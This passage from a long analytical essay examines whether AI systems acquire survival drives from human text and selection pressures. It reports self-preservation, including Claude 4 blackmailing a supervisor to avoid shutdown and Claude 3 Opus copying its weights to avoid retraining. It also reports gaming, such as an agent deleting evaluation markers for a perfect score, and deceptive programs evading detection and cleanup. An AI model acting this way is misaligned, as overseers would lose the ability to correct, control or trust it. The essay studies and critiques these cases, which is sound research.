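|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they trace to the human text that the models learned from. They think GPT-4o's less frequent attacks in the "game" version suggest that its earlier attacks were serious. The difference could equally suggest that the model wrote a desperate castaway in one version and a good-natured player in the other, or it could be due to chance. If the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve runs would be split between the two versions at least this unevenly about 8%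 of the time.

Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away while starving. Masumori and Ikegami treat self-sacrifice for the group as another survival strategy, but if survival instinct covers both killing and giving, we can't use it to predict either behavior.

They also ordered agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area, warning that the poison would soon kill them. Four models obeyed in only a third of runs, though three of them always obeyed when the path was safe. This is also weak evidence of a survival instinct, because a dead agent can't fetch treasure. Three other models always obeyed despite the poison, but they got only about half as far north as on safe ground, perhaps because the poison killed them on the way. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had no more reason to enter the poison than one that wanted to live.

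The term "survival instinct" therefore overstates the finding. The study suggests that some language models will act out a struggle for survival when a prompt describes one. Softer wording for the attacks gave similar results in preliminary runs, but the researchers report no version without any mention of death. They could have told agents that the session would end when a counter reached zero. If the attacks then stopped, that would suggest that the models had been responding to a familiar kind of story.

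### Changing what the text says about AI

A more direct test is to change the training text and see whether behaviour changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In these documents, AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

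The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The questions came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

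| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Little discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so the 45% and 51% are only weak evidence that the models favored wrongdoing. The fall to 9%, and to 6% in situations that the documents did not cover, is much more striking. Part of this drop remained after post-training. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

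Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on stories of bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they have not established this. They trained each model only once, and all of their models are far smaller than leading commercial systems.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a character into the training text. They had a language model add short comments to about a tenth of the documents. In these comments, a first-person narrator judged what it had just read by a written set of principles. The comments made up about half a percent of the text. In moral dilemmas, a three-billion-parameter model trained with these comments throughout pretraining favoured the misaligned option about 18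 percentage points less often than an ordinary model did. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the ordinary model ranked learning and creativity highest.

The narrator's voice seems to matter as well as the moral content. When the comments were in the third person, smaller models followed the principles about as closely as an ordinary model did. The improvement on the dilemmas also depended on post-training with replies in the narrator's style, which linked the Assistant to that character. In another test, the researchers removed every mention of a given principle from post-training. The model still cited the missing principle about a fifth as often as usual, so it must have learned it in pretraining.

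Minder and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that post-training selects a persona but can't install values that the model did not learn earlier. They found that comments added only near the end of pretraining did not change the model's priorities, whereas Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added late. The two teams used different texts and tests, so it is unclear how much timing matters.

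### Blackmail as a plot twist

Anthropic has used similar methods to investigate why Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which it had no tools. They think that when the model could read a company's emails and send its own, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

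They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the team had not written the stories with blackmail in mind.

Training on thousands of examples of an assistant resisting temptations very like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. These results make sense if the model is learning what kind of character the Assistant is, but they are difficult to explain if training only strengthens the behaviour it rewards.

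### Preferences without a drive

Heylighen accepts that language models absorb human values from text, but he calls these values "acquired preferences" because they come from people's writing and appear in response to prompts. He reserves the term "inherent values" for organisms, whose values help keep them alive.

According to Heylighen, a conversation that leads a model to write that it feels anxious changes nothing inside the network. Other users will notice no difference, and deleting the conversation removes every trace of the anxiety. Fear in a person, by contrast, changes her hormones, muscles and digestion, as well as what she does next.

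This is right about a passing mood, but a trait trained into the weights is present at the start of every conversation, so deleting one conversation does not remove it. Claude's preference for the harmless coin flip seems to be such a trait.

Heylighen also relies on the values in human writing to keep a model's plans ethical. But that writing includes thrillers, in which blackmail is often a plausible next step, and a model could absorb a desire for power from human text.

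Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, takes the opposite view. As a functionalist, she defines a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. On her account, a system values self-preservation if its internal states lead it to act in ways that require it to continue as it is, whether or not it fears death. She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus learned that its developers planned to retrain it to obey harmful requests. In one setting, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training.

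Sekatskaya concludes that such models already value their own survival. But the model rarely tried to escape without the threat of retraining, so it seems to have been protecting its values, as Bostrom would expect of an agent with almost any final goal, rather than seeking survival for its own sake.

Whether Heylighen or Sekatskaya is right hardly matters for predicting a single action. If a model copies its weights to another server, the copy exists whether the model had a drive or was playing a character who had one. The distinction becomes useful for predicting behavior over longer periods. Hunger grows until an animal eats, and describing the animal differently doesn't remove it. An acquired preference may disappear when the prompt describes a different character, and developers can weaken it by changing the model's training text.

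### Motives that change with the character

A model that imitates human text should show a mixture of motives that other explanations don't predict. People who fear death also feel loyalty and pride, and some give their lives for others. Haiku's gifts and Gemini's panic fit this mixture much better than they fit a calculation about what would help with a task, though training Haiku to be kind could also explain its gifts.

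The explanations also differ on what should change a model's behaviour. If a model resists shutdown only because staying on helps with its task, giving it a different name should make no difference. If training has given it a fixed drive to survive, calling the situation a game shouldn't matter much. If it is playing a character, both changes could have large effects, and so could the stories in its pretraining data.

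This account is hard to test because human writing contains every kind of character, so someone can always find one that matches what a model has done. A fair test has to specify in advance which character the model will imitate. The experiments that changed the training text come close to this, with mixed results. Stories about good AI improved behaviour in both Tice's and Kutasov's experiments, but stories about bad AI made little difference at first and seemed to improve behaviour after post-training. This is not what we would expect if models copied what they read.

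Pretraining text alone also cannot explain why OpenAI's o3 focused more and more on its grader during reinforcement learning. This tendency kept growing after the model had been trained on whatever people have written about pleasing examiners.

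## How does selection at several levels work, in life and in AI?

Reinforcement learning strengthened o3's attention to its grader, but training is only one of the processes that shape AI systems. Developers choose which trained models to release, customers choose which of those to use, and rival developers copy whatever seems to work. One of these processes can favor a trait that another selects against. Biologists use the term nested selection for the same situation in living things, where selection acts at once on units inside larger units, such as cells within individuals and individuals within groups.

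### Cells, bodies and groups

Most cells in a human body divide only when signals from the rest of the body permit it, though their distant ancestors lived alone and divided whenever they could. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a series of such changes, in which genes joined into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged into more complex cells, single cells formed bodies, and some animals formed colonies. Each time, the parts lost much of their independence, and their reproduction came to depend on that of the whole.

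Sometimes a mutation makes a cell ignore the body's signals. The cell divides more often than its neighbours and its daughter cells inherit the fault, so selection among cells favours it, and a cancer grows. A cancer that kills the body usually dies with it. Selection among bodies therefore favours animals whose cells repair their DNA and destroy themselves when badly damaged. Most animals also grow from one fertilised egg, which limits selection among their cells because the cells start out with almost identical genes.

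Selection among bodies sometimes prevails over selection among cells, and sometimes the reverse happens. A cancer that appears late in life has little effect on how many offspring an animal leaves, so selection among bodies barely opposes it. A few cancers have outlived the animals they began in. Rainey cites tumours of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have evolved as separate lineages over many generations.

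The interests of individuals and groups can conflict in the same way. A villager who skips his turn at repairing the dyke saves himself the work, and his fields stay dry as long as his neighbours keep repairing it. But if everyone does the same, the village will flood. Biologists have argued for decades about how often competition between groups has shaped animals, and many explain cooperation by the help that relatives give one another. Whatever the answer, one equation can describe selection at both levels.

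### The Price equation for two levels

The equation comes from the population geneticist George Price. Give each individual a number $z$, equal to 1 for someone who cooperates and 0 for someone who defects, and let $w$ be the number of offspring that individual leaves. Let $Z_g$ and $W_g$ be the averages of these numbers in group $g$, and $\bar z$ and $\bar w$ their averages in the whole population. The change in the share of cooperators over one generation, $\Delta\bar z$, then satisfies

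$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(W_g, Z_g) + \operatorname{E}_g\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_g(w, z)\right] + \operatorname{E}[\,w\,\Delta z\,]$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. On the right-hand side:

- $\operatorname{Cov}(W_g, Z_g)$ is selection between groups. It is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member.
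- $\operatorname{E}_g[\operatorname{Cov}_g(w, z)]$ is selection within groups, averaged over the groups. It is negative if cooperators leave fewer offspring than defectors in their own group.
- $\operatorname{E}[w\,\Delta z]$ is transmission. It measures how far offspring differ from their parents, and is zero if they always take after them.

Suppose group A has 80 cooperators and 20 defectors, and group B has 20 cooperators and 80 defectors. Each defector leaves 1 offspring plus twice the fraction of cooperators in its group, and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer than a defector in the same group. All offspring behave like their parents.

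| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring of all cooperators | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| Offspring of all defectors | 52 | 112 | 164 |
| Cooperators one generation later | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

Cooperators become less common within each group but more common overall. This happens because group A, where cooperators are common, produces 244 offspring and group B only 136.

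The average member of A leaves 2.44 offspring and the average member of B leaves 1.36, compared with 1.9 in the whole population. Each group is therefore 0.54 away from the average in offspring and 0.3 away in its share of cooperators, which makes the between-group term 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.162. Inside each group, the cost of cooperating gives a covariance of −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. So

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{0.162 - 0.032}{1.9} \approx 0.068$$

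which is the rise from 50% to 56.8%.

### Do lasting values serve every level at once?

A trait can spread without benefiting every level of selection, provided that its gain at one level outweighs its loss at another. In the example, cooperation spreads even though it is a disadvantage within both groups. Some people conclude from nested selection that the values which last are those that benefit every level at once, from the cell, person and family to the nation and species, but a lasting value need not do so.

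The cooperators' gain may not last, however. If the two groups never mix, cooperators reach about 70% of the population in the fifth generation and then decline towards zero, because by then nearly everyone lives in group A, where defectors always leave more offspring. A value can therefore survive without serving every level. Defection survives here but serves only the individual, since each member of an all-defector group leaves 1 offspring, compared with 2.8 in an all-cooperator group.

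The outcome depends partly on how much the groups differ. If A had started with 60% cooperators and B with 40%, with nothing else changed, the overall share would have fallen from 50% to 48.4%. When two groups of equal size average 50% cooperators, the overall share rises only if one group starts above about 66% and the other below about 34%.

The outcome also depends on what suppresses conflict within groups. Suppose each group punishes its defectors by reducing their offspring by 0.2 each, so that defecting no longer gives an advantage. Across the groups with 60% and 40% cooperators, the overall share of cooperators then rises to 51.1%. DNA repair and starting each body from a single egg similarly suppress conflict among cells.

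*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) finds both effects in simulations where individuals play a cooperation game within groups and groups also play one another. Stronger selection within groups reduced cooperation, while more randomness in how groups split increased cooperation by making groups differ more. But competition between groups did not always help cooperators. Without spatial structure, selection worked against cooperation at both levels, and cooperation lasted only where selection acted locally.

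Even where interests at different levels match, the reason may be that units at one level can no longer act against the other. Rainey gives the example of mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria. They have lost most of their genes and work under the control of the cell's nucleus. Their interests match the cell's because they can no longer reproduce without it.

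### Which levels exist in AI?

The table applies the same questions to AI. The speeds are rough, and "checkpoint" means a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Level | What varies | What carries over | What selects | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights within a training run | The values of the weights from step to step | The adjusted weights | The training objective, through the gradient | Seconds or minutes per step |
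| Training runs and checkpoints | Data, settings, random starting weights | Checkpoints, data and code | Developers, using test results | Days to months |
| Released models | Skills, manner, price | Weights, and outputs that others use as training data | Customers, and developers deciding what to build on | Months |
| Agents and prompts | Instructions, tools, memory, program code | Text and code | Users or automatic scoring | Minutes to weeks |
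| Companies | Products, routines, strategy | Routines and staff, imperfectly | Customers, investors and regulators | Months to years |
| Ideas | Training methods, beliefs about AI | Papers, code, conversation, training text | Whatever researchers and the public find useful or memorable | Days to decades |

Not every level in the table meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Within a training run there is usually one copy of each weight, and gradient descent adjusts it instead of selecting among several copies. Companies vary and compete, but as Rainey points out, they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey describes current language models as having "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating them but the models don't reproduce independently.

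*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes the type of training that most closely matches nested selection. Several AI agents learn at the same time, each improving by gradient descent. Every so often, the software replaces a weak agent with a copy of a strong one, which determines which agents' improvements continue.

Firms could become more like organisms. Rainey suggests that if a firm stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system, someone could copy that system into a new firm, which would then resemble its parent. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a version of the Price equation for organisations made up of people and AI systems. It has one term for selection between organisations and separate terms for selection among the people and among the AI systems inside them. An AI system could therefore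 do well inside a firm while making the firm less likely to survive.

These levels are less neatly nested than cells in bodies. A cell belongs to one body, but thousands of companies can use the same released model, and people can paste a prompt written for one model into another. This matters because selection between groups requires the groups to stay different. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* gives an idea of how different they must be.

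This 2026 paper models people who can avoid AI, use it to complement their own work, or let it replace that work. Using it as a complement benefits the group but disadvantages the individual. This use spread only when people learned almost entirely from their own group, above about 0.9 on a scale where 0 means everyone learns from everyone and 1 means people learn only from their own group. AI developers hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and imitate one another's products, so the boundaries between them are probably much weaker than this threshold.

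A company can run thousands of copies of one model with identical weights. Like cells that come from one egg, these copies give selection little to act on, at least until their instructions or memories differ.

### Programs that design their successors

In most rows of the table, people still produce the variants. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models what happens if AI programs design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. This allocation is the program's fitness. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, then

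$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

where $f_m$ is the fitness that humans give program $m$, and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that $m$ proposes $n$ as its successor. Humans control $f$ but not $Q$. A successor may have little in common with its parent, and no line ever returns to an earlier program, so the possible histories form an endlessly branching tree.

Harris uses a one-level Price equation to explain why fitness need not rise, even in biology. Selection raises average fitness, but mutation can lower it by more. When programs design their successors, offspring can differ from their parents far more than they would through a typical mutation. If each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, humans have nothing better to choose, and fitness can fall to zero.

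Long-run success therefore depends on more than a program's own fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations A's line is 3 times its original size, and B's is $2^9 = 512$ times. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent,

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

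where $Z_n(s)$ is the size of program $n$'s line after $s$ generations, starting from one unit. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. Over many generations, selection favours programs whose lines keep producing successful designs, even if their own results are unimpressive.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Locked copies work much like saved checkpoints, since a good design survives even if its other successors are worse.

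High fitness in AI programs is good for humans only if humans reward the right things. Harris considers a case where programs get more computing power both for being capable and for deceiving human evaluators, and where the two contributions to fitness vary independently and add up. If capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 3, only programs that are near the maximum on both come close to 13. Under the locking conditions, the population converges on these programs. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on an objective task instead of by human judgement. Programs might still cheat at the task, but they would no longer gain computing power by fooling people.

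This result depends heavily on deception having no drawbacks. If deception made a program worse at its work, or if evaluators ended every line of programs they caught deceiving them, the fittest program might be honest. Harris's model also leaves out communication, coalitions and shared code, and its programs can't respond to what humans do. It has only one level of selection, so it can't show what happens when a program's success harms the company that runs it. High average fitness also doesn't rule out disaster, because if one bad program could do unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be catastrophic even with nearly all programs close to maximum fitness.

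### Alignment tests as selection

Developers already test whether models behave as intended and use the results to decide which ones to keep. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) treats these tests as selection on a population of models. Fine-tuning a saved checkpoint or reusing its data corresponds to inheritance, changing the mixture of training data corresponds to mutation, and benchmark scores help determine which models later ones are built from.

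In the simulation, a model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how well it scores on the alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with correlation $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

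This gives 25% when the test is unrelated to real value, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and 0% when the correlation is perfect.

Eicher ran the simplest version 50 times at each setting, without mutation. With a correlation of zero, selection made deceptive beliefs more common, and they were 34.7% of all beliefs at the end. With a perfect correlation, none were left. Average real value rose from about −0.03 with zero correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation. Average test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so someone who saw only the scores could hardly have told a useless test from a perfect one.

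Mutation gave selection more variation to act on, and under strong selection it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, real value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher also finds it troubling that when 10% of beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The two figures count different things, since beliefs from the other clusters can also score well and do harm, so the comparison does not establish that deceptive beliefs tripled.

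Eicher then compared several remedies with an unchanged baseline. Making the test track real value more closely over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced real value when used alone. Combining both remedies with mutation raised real value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points. Eicher concludes that test scores also improved significantly, but the results show no detectable change in them ($p = 0.554$). Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

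These simulations used no real AI model, and the beliefs in them are independent of one another, unlike a network's concepts. The main result also follows largely from the set-up, since a test that tracks real value better will select better models. Still, the simulation shows a limit to Harris's suggestion. Replacing human judges with automatic scoring would not remove the deceptive beliefs in Eicher's model, because a belief there only has to score well and do harm to count as deceptive, even if it fools no one.

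### When variation is no longer blind

Eicher's mutations are blind, meaning they arise regardless of whether they will help. Biologists usually describe genetic mutations this way too. But a developer who changes a model's training data is trying to improve the model, and an agent that rewrites its own code is trying to improve itself. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much difference such deliberate changes could make.

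In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only those whose action suits that generation's conditions leave offspring. A line grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's probability of success. If they all chose the same one, a single bad generation would wipe them out. At the start, one action's probability of success rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a line with the new best behaviour, and the rest follow the old one. The table shows how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth caused by being badly adapted.

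| Type of evolution | How behaviour changes | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Each line keeps its behaviour, and the better-adapted line outgrows the other | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The badly adapted line also learns a tenth of the remaining difference in each generation and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, it also tries a new variant that closes up to half of the difference | 6.2 |

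The agent-directed population needs 3.9 generations when it has ten variants per generation instead of one. The Darwinian population is slow mainly because the best behaviour starts out rare. The better-adapted line gains about 8% per generation on its rival, so it needs roughly 114 generations just to become equally common.

These figures depend on generous assumptions about the agents, whose variants all move towards the best behaviour by a random distance. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it could never adapt if no member had the right behaviour at the start. The comparison therefore illustrates the advantage of directed variation but doesn't predict how fast a real AI system would improve.

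Lo and Zhao also consider an agent whose evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the evaluator favours choosing the action 55% of the time when 60% is best. The agent approaches 55% as reliably as it would have approached 60%, and by the evaluator's measure it keeps improving. Generating more variants only gets it to 55% sooner.

Selection between lines still depends on actual offspring, so the line with the right behaviour eventually takes over. But its advantage over a line at 55% is only about 0.5% per generation, so if it starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,800 generations to become as common as the other. Selection at a higher level can correct an error at a lower one, but only slowly, and only if some line has avoided the error.

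Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep changes that score well on tests. One agent earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use. Like a cancer cell, the agent succeeded in its own competition by defeating a safeguard.

A network's random starting weights and many accidental differences between training runs can fairly be called blind variation. Gradient steps, developers' deliberate choices and agents' edits to their own code fit that description poorly, because the aim behind each change helps to predict its result before any selection takes place.

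But a change aimed at one trait can have unplanned effects on others. The models that learned to write insecure code, for example, also expressed hostility to humans. Knowing what the developers wanted does little to help predict side effects like this. Whether such a trait spreads depends on who notices it and which models they then copy.

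## Will competition among AI systems breed self-serving drives?

Developers mostly copy AI systems that people find useful, which suggests that competition should make AI more helpful. Hendrycks (2023), however, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and armed forces will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that the agents that spread furthest will tend to deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown.

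### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build unselfish systems, but Hendrycks expects these to lose to their rivals.

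To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Companies and users already adapt AI systems to different tasks, with different goals and restrictions, which provides variation. Developers copy code, reuse training data and imitate rival products, which provides heredity. Some systems also succeed more than others, because people run more copies of the ones that work well and drop the rest.

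Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" because traits can be passed on without anything like birth. In one of his examples, Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built its Edge browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival product. The Price equation allows for this because it requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

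The second premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or program spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made a lion care for every cub would spread less than genes that made him kill other males' cubs.

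Hendrycks compares two AI agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can and a few things more, so it will sometimes get better results. He also compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of a company's daily operations. Suppose owners switch off 10% of the remaining copies of the easily removed agent each month, but only 2% of the embedded one. After two years, about 8% of the easily removed agent's copies are still running, compared with about 62% of the embedded agent's.

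An AI agent can outlast its competitors without wanting to survive, for example because its job is awkward to hand over. Such an agent meets Hendrycks's definition of selfishness, but we can infer little from that about how it would behave in a new situation. Animals inherited wants because their genes could not specify every action in advance. Selection among AI systems would produce similar drives only if agents with a general wish to keep running did better than agents with some narrow habit that had the same effect.

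Hendrycks also points out that AI generations could be very short, so millions or billions might pass within one human lifetime. This would speed up selection but would not determine its direction.

### Selection by people who plan ahead

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Their counterexample is dog breeding, which meets the same conditions because puppies differ, they take after their parents, and some dogs have more offspring than others. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

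Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations can meet them in very different ways. Boudry and Friederich describe these differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. Animals in the wild are close to the textbook case. Empires and most computer viruses are marginal cases. Empires can grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, while most computer viruses copy themselves but do not mutate. The table applies some of these dimensions to AI.

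| Dimension | Animals in the wild | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes an entirely new design |
| Route of inheritance | Mostly from parents to offspring | Also between rival products |
| What decides which variants spread | Survival and reproduction, without a plan | Developers, customers and regulators, who can foresee some of the effects |

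Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Even if every variant arose at random, the result would depend on who chose among them and why. They call selection domestication when humans control reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because it did not make slightly different copies of itself that competed to become GPT-5.

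A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for killing would be domesticating them too. So Boudry and Friederich argue that AI's character will depend on what the people selecting it want, and they do not predict that it will be docile. They also argue that Hendrycks's conclusion requires selection without a planner. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. He is right if the question is whether selection is taking place, but the difference is very important for predicting what selection will produce.

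People choosing among AI systems, like breeders, can select only for traits they can detect. A system that understood how they were choosing might hide the traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is less reassuring if a system has already acquired a self-serving tendency from reinforcement learning or human text, because selection could then preserve it. Harmful traits can also go undetected when no system is deliberately hiding them, as the deceptive beliefs in Eicher's simulation did.

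### Does a market act like a breeder?

No single person decides which AI systems spread, and competition among companies may produce a result that none of them wanted. Hendrycks thinks competition has already weakened some safety properties. Programmers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but people understood much less about how they worked.

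Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of competition that made technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who are afraid of crashing, so they investigate accidents thoroughly and advertise their safety records. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, although critics had predicted that competing companies would cut corners.

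These examples show that competition need not reward danger, but AI may lack some of the conditions that helped in those cases. A plane crash is easy to notice and its victims include the airline's own customers, whereas a deceptive AI system may harm people who didn't choose it, or do harm that nobody discovers. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor can, and that its workings are largely opaque. They compare its developers with early plant breeders, who knew nothing of DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. But they see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness in particular.

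Flattery shows why this question is hard to settle by looking at current AI systems. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful as a trait that helps an AI system spread, such as by telling users what they want to hear. In a later essay, Boudry cites the same flattery as a sign of domestication, because it comes from pressure to please people. Both descriptions fit, since a flattering model gives users something they like but may leave them worse off. Distinguishing a self-serving drive from an eagerness to please would require a case where pleasing the user made the model less likely to stay in use.

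### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the dispute moved to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral populations.

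Small versions of the ecosystem scenario already exist. In the digital environment Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, with no human choosing among them. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such experiments produce parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. These results support the claim, accepted by both sides, that AI systems could become selfish if left to reproduce and compete by themselves. Researchers have confined these programs to their own computers.

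The two sides disagree about how close current AI is to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues think some methods are approaching one, citing mainly the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry counts it as domestication because humans chose the programming tests that largely decide which agents produce offspring. But the agent that got a perfect score by cheating shows that humans can control reproduction without getting what they want.

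Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication will continue to work on AI. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that farmers selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect how easy they were to control. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans can control animals because humans have more of that ability. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. This shows that skill need not bring a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, so we can infer little from it about a system that can send emails, run code and spend money.

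When a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, customers and criminals can all alter and copy it. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval agriculture, in which thousands of farmers each saved the seeds they preferred. Because their preferences differed, they bred many varieties. He thinks AI systems would similarly be less likely to all become selfish if many people with different aims were selecting them. That seems right if their aims really differ, but having many selectors offers little protection if nearly all of them want more engagement or lower costs.

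The two sides disagree less about what would happen if AI systems did escape. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading across the internet, and 100 of them happen to be able to avoid detection. Each round of cleaning removes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the evasive ones. If no copies reproduce between rounds, the numbers are as follows.

| Rounds of cleaning | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
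|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 99% |

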